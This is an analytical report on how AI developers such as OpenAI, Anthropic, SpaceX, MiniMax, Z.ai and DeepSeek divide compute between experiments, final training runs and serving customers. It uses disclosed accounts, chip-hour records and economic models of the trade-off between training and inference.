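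Pichai has described Google's compute priorities more clearly than the amounts. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reported an October interview in which Pichai said DeepMind's research and model development get first claim on compute. Google then plans for its other businesses, and gives up some short-term Cloud revenue as a result. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a fuller account in Chinese by 龙, describes the commitment as enough compute to stay at the frontier of AI, which Pichai called non-negotiable.

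A first claim on compute doesn't guarantee DeepMind the largest share, because Google could meet all of DeepMind's requests and still send half of its compute to Cloud. Pichai did not say how much compute research receives or how much revenue Google gives up. Cloud has still grown quickly. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion as cash flow stays* (Gerut, 2026) reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on capital expenditure that quarter. In July, Ashkenazi had said that supply was still short and that demand was strong from both Cloud customers and Google's own businesses (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

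### Meta

The nearest equivalent from Meta is a forecast from early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure that year would go to its "core business", which includes recommendation systems, and less than half to generative AI. Epoch AI points out that generative AI could still have received more AI compute than recommendation systems, because core business also includes spending on things other than AI. In its hypothetical case, 70% of capital expenditure goes to AI of any kind. The other 30% counts as core business, so recommendation systems need only another 21% to bring core business to 51%. Generative AI would get the remaining 49%, which is 70% of the spending on AI. If all capital expenditure went to AI, however, generative AI would get less than half of the AI spending.

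Meta also made the forecast before it reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired heavily for it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but did not say who counted as a researcher or whether this included compute for large training runs and inference.

Epoch AI's estimate that the lab used about half of Meta's compute therefore depends mostly on other analysts. Some of them said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added that year to the lab. There is firmer evidence for the lab's minimum share in 2024, when Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. That cluster was roughly 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time.

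None of this evidence separates the compute the lab uses for research from the compute it uses to run its models for users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the boundary of the lab's work as uncertain, because frontier research may overlap with work on recommendation systems. Those systems use large transformers, the same type of neural network as language models, so an improvement to one could help the other.

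### SpaceX

SpaceX's May 2026 filing to list its shares gives a rough indication of how its AI business divides its costs. Epoch AI reports that "infrastructure and cloud computing" expenses rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion under research and development (R&D) and by $412 million under cost of revenue, so R&D accounted for 78% of the increase. This is not research's share of compute, because the expenses include the costs of running X and exclude depreciation of SpaceX's own AI chips, which rose by another $1.67 billion.

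The filing gives more detail about compute that SpaceX leases to other developers rather than using for research or its own customers. In 2026, SpaceX began leasing part of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two large groups of data centres near Memphis, to competing developers. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower fee in the first two months. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

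Anthropic, which was short of compute, leased all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October 2026, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has a lease for $150 million a month. At full price, the three leases bring in $2.32 billion a month, or nearly $28 billion a year.

If SpaceX used the chips it leases to Google for its own experiments, it would give up about $11 billion a year in rent. Epoch AI assumes that these are Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. On that assumption, Google pays about $4.50 per hour of H100-equivalent capacity, several times Epoch AI's estimate of what the same capacity costs on Google's own chips. A developer with no outside tenants also gives something up when it uses chips for research, but there is no rental contract from which to estimate the amount.

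If Anthropic and Reflection pay the same rate as Google, Anthropic's $1.25 billion would pay for about 380,000 H100 equivalents and Reflection's $150 million for about 46,000. The three leases would then cover about 700,000, half of the 1.4 million that SpaceX had in mid-2026. That share should fall as SpaceX adds chips, since Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027.

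SpaceX was able to lease compute to Anthropic without reducing its own lab's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents left in mid-2026, up from about 0.6 million at the end of 2025. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because it subtracts only Colossus 1. When SpaceX signed the lease, it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and most of the chips in Colossus 1 were of Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The leases show that SpaceX preferred the rent to additional research compute, at least for a while, but not that it would have given up a major training run for the money.

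If research became more valuable to SpaceX, the notice period would let it take back the chips it leases to Anthropic within about three months and use them for research. Google, by Pichai's account, plans its capacity two to three years ahead. The same notice period means that Anthropic could lose a large block of compute quickly.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used their listing documents to separate research compute from inference compute.

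| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other expenses | 86 | 48 |
| Research share of compute | 79% | 95% |

Both shares are well above the 60% that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025. Research would still account for most of the compute at both companies even if all the "other" expenses were compute for free users, which is very unlikely. Its share would then be 53% at MiniMax and 76% at Z.ai, not counting the equipment that Z.ai owns.

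The companies' small revenue explains most of the difference from Anthropic. MiniMax spent $0.72 on inference for each dollar of revenue, compared with $0.60 at Anthropic, so its customers were not unusually cheap to serve. But MiniMax spent $2.70 on research compute for each dollar of revenue and Z.ai spent $6.80, compared with about $0.90 at Anthropic. A developer that wants to compete at the frontier needs a lot of research compute even if it has few customers, although only a minority of that compute at these two companies went to final training runs.

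Both companies also publish the parameters of some of their models, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. Inference by outside users costs the developer nothing and does not appear in its accounts. The 79% and 95% are therefore research's shares of the developers' own spending, and its share of all the compute used on their models was lower.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has not published accounts, but it has disclosed chip-hours for both a training run and serving users. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, gives 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for the final training run. In an overview of its serving system a few months later, DeepSeek reported that it had used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, to run V3 and its reasoning model R1 over 24 hours in late February 2025. At that rate, a year of serving would take:

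226.75 × 8 × 8,760 hours = 15.9 million chip-hours

This is 5.7 times as much as the V3 run. DeepSeek's users would have consumed the equivalent of the whole run in 64 days.

The V3 figure covers only part of DeepSeek's research, so it does not show that DeepSeek used 85% of its compute for customers and 15% for research. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as the technical report notes. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 and all work on later models. Including this work could easily make research the larger share. If DeepSeek had kept 2,048 chips, the number it used to train V3, busy with research for a full year, that research would have used 17.9 million chip-hours, more than serving customers did.

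The serving figure is also uncertain because it extrapolates a year from a single day, soon after R1 had made DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly popular. Like the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, it excludes the compute other companies use to run the published models on their own chips. The ratio of serving to training would also be lower than 5.7 to 1 if measured in operations, because inference usually has lower utilisation than training.

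According to DeepSeek's overview, the company also moved chips between the two uses within a day, running its models on more servers when demand was high and returning some to research and training at night. Serving took 278 servers at its peak, about 51 more than the average. If DeepSeek had enough servers for the peak and gave research every server that serving did not need, research would gain 3.6 million chip-hours a year, more than the entire V3 run used.

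## Experiments and final training runs within the research budget

The final training runs that produce released models use a minority of research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For periods ending in 2025, they estimate 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Olmo 3 and Moshi, two smaller projects with records of actual chip use, spent 18% and under 4% on final runs. Even if each of these shares were doubled, final runs would still be a minority. The rest of the budget covers experiments and other work, but its breakdown is much less clear.

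### Estimating the cost of final runs

Each company's share is the estimated cost of its final runs divided by its research compute spending. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the spending figures come from their listing documents. MiniMax spent $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. Denain and Wu allowed one quarter between spending and release, so they counted the models that MiniMax released in 2025 and those that Z.ai released between October 2024 and September 2025.

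Neither company reports what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu took the number of operations in each run mostly from Epoch AI's database of models, and converted it to dollars by assuming a chip utilisation rate and a price per chip-hour. Where a developer had disclosed too little about a model, they used a range for the number of operations.

Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find out how much these assumptions mattered. It calculated the total cost 50,000 times, each time picking a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each repetition used one price and one set of utilisation rates for all of a company's models, because Denain and Wu think these depend mainly on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled, making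 the estimates look more precise than they are.

The largest uncertainty for MiniMax comes from its video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They say this is about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. They find a large cost plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

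Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This underestimates the share for its other models, because the research budget still includes what MiniMax spent developing Hailuo. If Hailuo took a third of the research budget, matching its part of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

The $141 million may also be too low, because Epoch AI's other breakdown of MiniMax's accounts gives almost the same amount for only the first three quarters of 2025. If that breakdown is right, the four-quarter total must be higher. Adding another quarter at the same average rate would reduce the share from 22.6% to about 17%.

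### The GPT-4.5 calculation

OpenAI's share depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Its ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With round numbers inside those ranges:

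60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 = $346 million

This is 7% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and about 70% of the $480 million implied by a 9.6% share for all final runs. Using the three low values gives $130 million, and using the three high values gives $1.19 billion. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges, but even $1.19 billion would be only 24% of research compute.

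The other models add less to the total, but their cost estimates span even wider ranges. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $19 million to $94 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, the video model Sora Turbo would cost about $2 million to $190 million, a hundredfold range.

The estimate of OpenAI's spending on research compute is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI spread some of its costs over. Final training runs would account for 12% of that spending if the total were $4 billion instead of $5 billion, and 8% if it were $6 billion. They would have had to cost $2.5 billion, about five times their estimated cost, to make up half of the $5 billion.

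OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave some independent support for this in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), saying that more compute goes to exploration than to training "the actual artifact". His remark is as consistent with a 60/40 split as with a 90/10 one. Every month or two, Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 research projects and allocate compute accordingly.

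### What the rest of the budget pays for

If final runs cost OpenAI $480 million, about $4.5 billion, or 90%, of its research compute spending went to other things. This spending covered experiments, synthetic data, evaluation, unreleased models, failed large runs, and idle time on rented chips. OpenAI has not published the breakdown, so 90% is an upper limit on the share for experiments.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million H100-hours for the whole Olmo 3 project, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Final training runs took 1.49 million of those hours, or 18%. The other 82% went to development, which includes failed runs as well as experiments.

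Those totals exclude synthetic data, because the institute generated it on a different type of chip whose hours are not comparable. Energy use allows a rough comparison. By Morrison and colleagues' carbon figures, which are proportional to energy use in their method, synthetic data took about 17% of the energy, final runs 16% and development 68%. Generating data therefore used slightly more energy than all the final runs, and counting everything outside the final runs as experiments would overstate the energy used for experiments by a quarter.

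Development's share of chip-hours also varied by stage. It was 68.5% in pre-training, where each final run is large, 91% to 93% in reinforcement learning, and 97.5% in mid-training, where the institute tried many mixtures of text before a fairly short final run. Morrison and colleagues had put development at about half of the total for an earlier set of models. They attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each needs its own round of experiments.

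Idle chips add to the cost of a run even while it is under way. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one group of chips generated attempts at tasks and another used those attempts to adjust the model's parameters. The second group spent about 75% of its time waiting for the first, despite considerable engineering work to reduce the delay.

### The Moshi records

The most detailed public record of research compute is for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model that can hold a spoken conversation in real time. Kyutai, a privately funded French lab, built it over nine months and gave outside researchers its logs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logs cover 3,534 training runs. Kyutai supplied only totals for Helium, the text model on which it built Moshi. The whole project took about 3 million chip-hours.

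| Use | Share of Moshi's compute |
|---|---|
| Designing and tuning the models | 71% |
| Ablation studies and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | about 10% |
| Debugging | about 4% |
| Final training runs | under 4% |

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a design to measure what that part contributes. Kyutai did most of its ablation studies after training the final model, to support its scientific paper and prepare the release. These later experiments could not have informed that model's design. A company that publishes little about its methods might use less compute for such studies.

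Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs, or 42% of the total, because of bugs, mistaken settings or poor results. It stopped most of them quickly, so together they used only about as much compute as 80 ablation runs. Perfect debugging would therefore have saved at most 14% of the project's compute. Decisions about a few large experiments affected far more, since 13% of the runs took 89% of the compute and 19 runs took 30%.

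López-Rauhut and colleagues also divided the compute by what the chips were doing within each run, and found that 90% went to training and 10% to evaluating models during the runs. This 10% overlaps with the uses in the table, so a developer that counted evaluation separately would report less experiment compute from the same logs.

Moshi's share for final runs is unusually low partly because few people had built anything like it, and the team had no established rules for predicting how a large speech model would behave from a small one. The final run for Helium, a fairly standard language model, took 15.5% of the compute, close to the figure for Olmo 3. Kyutai was also a new lab, so its records include early exploration that an older lab might have done under a previous project.

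| Developer or project | What the total covers | Unit | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company, 2024 | Dollars | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Company, October 2024 to September 2025 | Dollars | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Company, July 2024 to June 2025 | Dollars | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | One model family, without synthetic data | Chip-hours | 18% |
| Moshi | One speech model | Chip-hours | Under 4% |
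| Helium | Moshi's text model | Chip-hours | 15.5% |

Morrison and colleagues regard the agreement between Olmo 3's figures and the companies' as a sign that the pattern is general. This is encouraging, but the totals cover different things. A company's research budget includes long-term work and abandoned projects that may not belong to any released model, and the Olmo 3 total leaves out synthetic data.

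Moshi was also a much smaller project. At $2 per chip-hour, all the work on it would have cost $6 million to $7 million, while OpenAI spent roughly 800 times as much on research compute in 2024. The training run for GPT-4.5 alone is estimated to have taken more than 50 times as many chip-hours as the whole Moshi project. Kyutai could run many of its experiments at the full size of the model. Frontier developers can rarely do that, so they rely more on small experiments and on predictions from them. That would tend to raise the share of research compute that goes to final runs, but frontier developers also pursue hundreds of projects at once, which would tend to lower it.

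### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier might avoid much of this exploration by copying. It can read published papers, hire researchers from the leaders, or train on the output of the leaders' models, which is usually called distillation. It also benefits from knowing that an approach works. If copying lets followers skip many experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do.

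Denain and Wu compared the three companies to test this prediction. MiniMax's 22.6% fits it, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. Z.ai's 12.3% is too close to OpenAI's 9.6% to count as support. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on Hailuo, so Denain and Wu reasonably call the evidence inconclusive.

Even with better data, the share of research compute spent on final runs would be a poor test of copying's effect, because copying can make the final run cheaper too. If a follower needed only a tenth of the leader's experiments and, thanks to distillation, a tenth of its final training, the two companies' shares would be equal even though the follower had saved 90% on both. In absolute terms, MiniMax spent about $109 million on research compute outside final runs and Z.ai about $189 million, compared with OpenAI's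 $4.5 billion. Copying may explain part of that difference, but both companies also had far less money and weaker models.

The Moshi records come closer to a direct test. To make training data, Kyutai built a speech generator that was a variant of Moshi's main model, with slightly different later stages of training. In one of those stages, which Kyutai calls post-training, the final run used 0.9% of the stage's total compute for the main model and 10.6% for the generator. The total was therefore about 110 times the compute of the final run for the main model and about 9 times for the generator. Knowing what works evidently saves many experiments, but Kyutai had full access to its own code, data and the people who had made the earlier mistakes. A rival would have to work out much of this from outside.

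Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying helps followers but probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Reproducing a method takes time and trial runs, and the leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Distillation is the most promising route, and the article's guess is that it could reduce the compute needed several-fold. A follower would probably still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself, because models learn some skills best from their own trial and error.

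The price of a final run can therefore understate what it costs to compete. Fortune (2025) reported in a June headline that MiniMax's reasoning model M1 had cost 200 times less to train than GPT-4. But MiniMax spent about $141 million on research compute over the surrounding year, most of it on work other than final runs.

### GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

A company's final training runs can use less compute even as its research uses more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had taken far more than the one before. In the same period, OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

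The main reason was a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The actual saving varies with the task, and Epoch AI presents the numbers only as a rough guide.

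OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or given a smaller model so much post-training that its total compute exceeded GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks either would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs suitable tasks and graders, which take time to build, and experiments cost more on a larger model because each attempt at a task costs more to generate. OpenAI also faced strong competition. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By the article's calculation, continuing the old trend would have meant pre-training GPT-5 with 10²⁷ operations. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $1.9 billion, a fifth of the projected research budget.

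On this account, a shortage of compute for experiments helped limit the size of the final run. Developers usually need experiments to show that a large run is worth its cost, so the two uses partly complement each other, even though they compete for the same chips.

Growth in reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say where the final run begins and ends. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months. Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much longer than a year, but by then post-training would be a major expense, and a developer could repeat it on the same base model.

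A developer that updates a model repeatedly may have no single final run. It can resume training an existing model on a new set of tasks and release the result if it performs well. Those chip-hours count as a final run only if the company releases the update, and otherwise count as exploration. Epoch AI faced this problem with OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, for which it assumed between 1% and 100% of the original model's compute. More frequent releases would raise the measured share of compute used for final runs even if researchers did the same work.

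If a developer trains a large model mainly to generate synthetic data for a smaller one, and releases only the smaller one, the compute used to train the large model is arguably part of what went into the release, but Denain and Wu's definition counts it as exploration.

### Models released in 2026

No published estimate gives the share of research compute that went to final training runs at a frontier developer in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists new estimates of total compute spending in November 2026, but none of how compute is divided within research. In mid-2026, an Epoch AI summary still listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

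Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would learn to use post-training at a larger scale. That would not necessarily raise final runs' share of research budgets, which have also grown quickly. Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. A final run costing $500 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would have been at most 8% of that, and one costing five times as much would have been at most 38%. Anthropic's share could therefore have been below OpenAI's 9.6% or well above MiniMax's 22.6%, depending on the size of one or two runs that it has not disclosed.

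## Why a developer would choose one split over another

More training can make a model cheaper to run, so a developer that wants the lowest total bill will usually spend heavily on both training and running it. Research costs money before it earns any, so a company whose sales are growing fast has reason to give research a larger share. Because many chips can be used either for research and training or for serving customers, a developer can compare what one more chip would earn in each use. The first of these explanations covers only the training of a released model, while the other two also cover experiments.

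### Cheaper answers from more training

A developer can often reach the same performance with different splits of compute between training and inference. It can train a small model on more text until it matches a larger one, and then use less compute for each answer. Or it can train with less compute and let the model reason for longer, or answer many times and keep the best attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson compared such techniques in 2023 and found, as a rule of thumb, that each could cut training or inference compute about tenfold, in exchange for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other.

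Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a split from this trade-off. Suppose that T is the compute used to train a model, c is the compute used for each query, and performance stays the same as long as

T^a × c^b = constant

The exponents a and b measure how much training and inference each contribute to performance. If customers send Q queries, inference takes I = Q × c in total, and the developer wants the lowest possible T + I. Raising training compute by 1% costs 1% of T. It also lets the developer reduce the compute per query by about a/b percent at the same performance, which saves a/b percent of I. More training is worthwhile until the cost equals the saving:

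T = (a/b) × I, so T ÷ I = a/b

If multiplying training compute by some factor lets a developer divide inference compute by the same factor without losing performance, total compute is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. With ten times as much training and a tenth as much inference, it would use 10 for each, and the total would fall from 101 to 20 zettaFLOP.

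The number of queries affects the training and inference budgets but not the ratio between them. If a = b, a hundredfold increase in queries calls for ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much compute per query, so total inference compute also rises tenfold.

Epoch AI's article lists the widest range over which each technique works. Dividing one range by the other gives a rough value for a/b, and so for training's share, a/(a + b).

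| Technique | Range in training compute (powers of ten) | Range in inference compute (powers of ten) | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | About 1 | About 1 | 50% |
| Tree search, used in game-playing systems | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
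| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

None of these shares is far from half. Training and inference would differ tenfold only if a/b were below 0.1 or above 10.

Later evidence, from models that reason before answering, suggests a similar range. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model with a tenth of another's training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300), which implies a training share of 54%. But a smaller model uses less compute per token. If that model had about a third as many parameters, it needed only about five times the inference compute, and the implied share falls to 40%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times the inference compute often helps as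 much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, which implies a share of 50% to 67%.

The Chinchilla formula, published in 2022, gives the number of parameters and the amount of text that produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes that compute, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each inference token. By its calculation, a developer that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects customers to use 10 trillion tokens should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%. These figures imply that training's share of the model's lifetime compute rises from about a third to 57%.

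The developer must predict demand before training the model. In this example, the smaller model takes 29% more training compute, which is wasted if demand is low. The saving also depends on small models continuing to improve with very long training. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that they kept improving, but more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predict.

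In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to models that attempt a problem several times. They gave every model the same inference compute, so a model a tenth of the size got ten times as many attempts. Based on 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, they forecast that the best model is much smaller than the one given by the Chinchilla formula and is trained on far more text. They fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their result covers which model to train within those budgets, but not how to divide compute between training and inference.

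The rule calls for near-equal spending on inference and T, the compute that goes into the released model, which is roughly the final training run. It does not imply that research and customers should get equal shares, because research also includes experiments. Experiments find better methods, which reduce the compute needed for any level of performance and can benefit many later models, but the rule takes those methods as given. If final runs used as much compute as inference but made up only a tenth of research compute, research would take 91% of the total. In 2024, OpenAI spent an estimated quarter as much on final runs as on inference, but almost three times as much on research as a whole as on inference.

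In principle, the formula could include a third exponent for experiments, and the developer would then divide its spending in proportion to all three. That exponent would be much harder to measure. Researchers can train two models of different sizes and compare them, but they can't easily observe how good a model would have been after half as many years of experiments.

Even where the trade-off applies, Epoch AI notes elsewhere that it holds only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten. A developer that cannot further reduce the compute needed to run its models, and still faces enormous demand, would devote more compute to inference than the rule implies.

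### Research as an investment in later sales

Experiments fit more naturally into an account that treats all research as an investment. A developer pays for research this year to have a better model to sell next year, so it should compare this year's research with next year's sales. For illustration, suppose that a developer always spends half as much on research compute as it expects to spend on customer inference the following year. If inference grows by a factor of g each year, research's share of this year's compute is

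0.5g ÷ (1 + 0.5g)

If a developer sets research compute at half of next year's inference compute and inference triples each year, research uses 1.5 times as much compute as current inference, or 60% of the total. If inference grows by a factor of 1.3 instead, the same policy gives research 39%. The one-half is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured it.

The growth rates in the illustration are realistic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. It also describes a possible slowdown in which revenue goes from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50%, and finally by the 20% to 30% typical of mature technology companies. In the illustration, research's share would fall from 60% to 50%, then 43%, and finally 38%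 to 39%. But revenue can grow faster than inference compute if chips serve customers more efficiently or prices rise. If revenue triples while inference compute only doubles, research's share is 50% rather than 60%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more extreme example in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In it, a company trains a model for $1 billion, and the next year that model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. Including the training cost, the model makes a profit of $2 billion. That same year, the company also spends $10 billion training its successor, so it loses $7 billion overall. Research takes 91% of its compute because the company is preparing for a business ten times as large. Amodei argued that a loss in a given year may reflect growth rather than unprofitable models.

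Epoch AI tested this claim on GPT-5 and found that the model probably did not pay for itself. OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion during the four months in which GPT-5 was its leading model, and cost about $4 billion in inference compute. That left $2 billion, but OpenAI had spent roughly $5 billion on research and development, including staff, in the four months before the launch. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have had to remain the leading model for ten months to recover that sum. The comparison is rough because some of the $5 billion paid for work that will help later models, and GPT-5 benefited from earlier work.

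How much research is worth also depends on how much more customers will pay for a better model. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) analyses this for a company with no competitors. It assumes that each customer starts buying only when quality passes a certain level, so a company with a better model can attract more customers and charge higher prices. If demand rises with the logarithm of quality, so that each gain in quality adds less demand than the last, the most profitable training budget grows by at most about 4.1 times a year. If demand rises in direct proportion to quality, the limit is 7.6 times.

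Hao and Merrill concluded from these limits that training compute, which grows about fivefold a year, is growing too fast in the logarithmic case. But the fivefold figure measures growth in operations, and the limits apply to growth in dollars spent. They assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending on training grows only about 3.65 times a year, which is below both limits. Developers could still be spending the wrong amount, because the limits apply to the growth of spending rather than its level, and the model leaves out experiments.

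### What companies project

OpenAI plans to spend a large share of its compute budget on research over several years. It expects to spend $665 billion on training and operating its models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays a report by The Information. The Decoder puts training at nearly $440 billion, or 66%. If the rest is inference, OpenAI plans to spend almost twice as much on training.

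In the illustration above, a 66% share would require inference to grow almost fourfold every year. If OpenAI expects inference only to double each year, it plans to spend about as much on research each year as on all of the next year's inference, which is twice what the illustration assumes. A total for several years cannot show whether the share falls as growth slows. But most of the spending probably comes in the later years, so the share could fall steeply only if it started even higher or if training spending barely grew for a time.

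These forecasts change quickly. The Decoder reported that in 2025, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted, and as much as $19 billion in 2026. The Information found that OpenAI had projected about $235 billion in costs to train and run its models through 2028, while Anthropic's optimistic forecast was less than a third of that, despite similar projected revenue growth. Anthropic's spending has since outgrown that forecast, reaching an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if that rate grew no further, Anthropic's total would exceed a third of OpenAI's figure around the start of 2028.

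### What the last chip earns

To earn the most, a developer should move chips between serving customers and running experiments until one more chip would be worth as much in either use. Suppose the least valuable chip serving customers earns $5 an hour, and one more chip for experiments would add $8 an hour to the value of future profits. The developer should then move that chip to experiments, even though it has to turn away a customer. As it moves more chips, it gives up better-paying customers for less promising experiments, so the gap narrows until the two values are equal.

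A company's accounts show average returns, which can be very different from what one more chip would earn. Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2026, so each dollar spent on serving paying customers supported almost $7 of sales. Another dollar spent this way would have earned that much only if more customers were waiting to buy at the same prices. If they were, and Anthropic still kept the chips for research, it must have expected the research to be worth even more.

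The same problem affects the ratio of revenue to compute cost, which Anthropic aims to keep improving, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Moving a chip from research to serving paying customers raises this ratio immediately, while research raises it only if it leads to more sales later. A company that tried to maximise the ratio each quarter would therefore do too little research.

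A developer can compare uses of compute most easily when any chip can do any job. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If a chip is much better at serving customers than at training, its owner has less to gain from moving it to training. A developer can also rent chips to another company, as SpaceX has done, so research and serving customers should each be worth at least as much as the rent.

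### Why research does not take everything

In the interview with Patel, Amodei said every developer's research share should settle between none and all of its compute. A company that used all its compute for training would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy compute for the next year. One that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. Amodei used 50% as a round number for the research share and said it was not exactly Anthropic's target.

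The argument for spending well under 100% of compute on research relies on diminishing returns. Amodei assumes that returns to research are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute brings the same improvement. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If a company with $100 billion of compute raises research from $50 billion to $70 billion, its research budget is only 1.4 times as large, and the last dollar adds about 29% less than it would have at $50 billion. Amodei suggests that the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. By the same assumption, a company spending only $5 billion on research would gain ten times as much from another dollar as one spending $50 billion, so it should not neglect research either.

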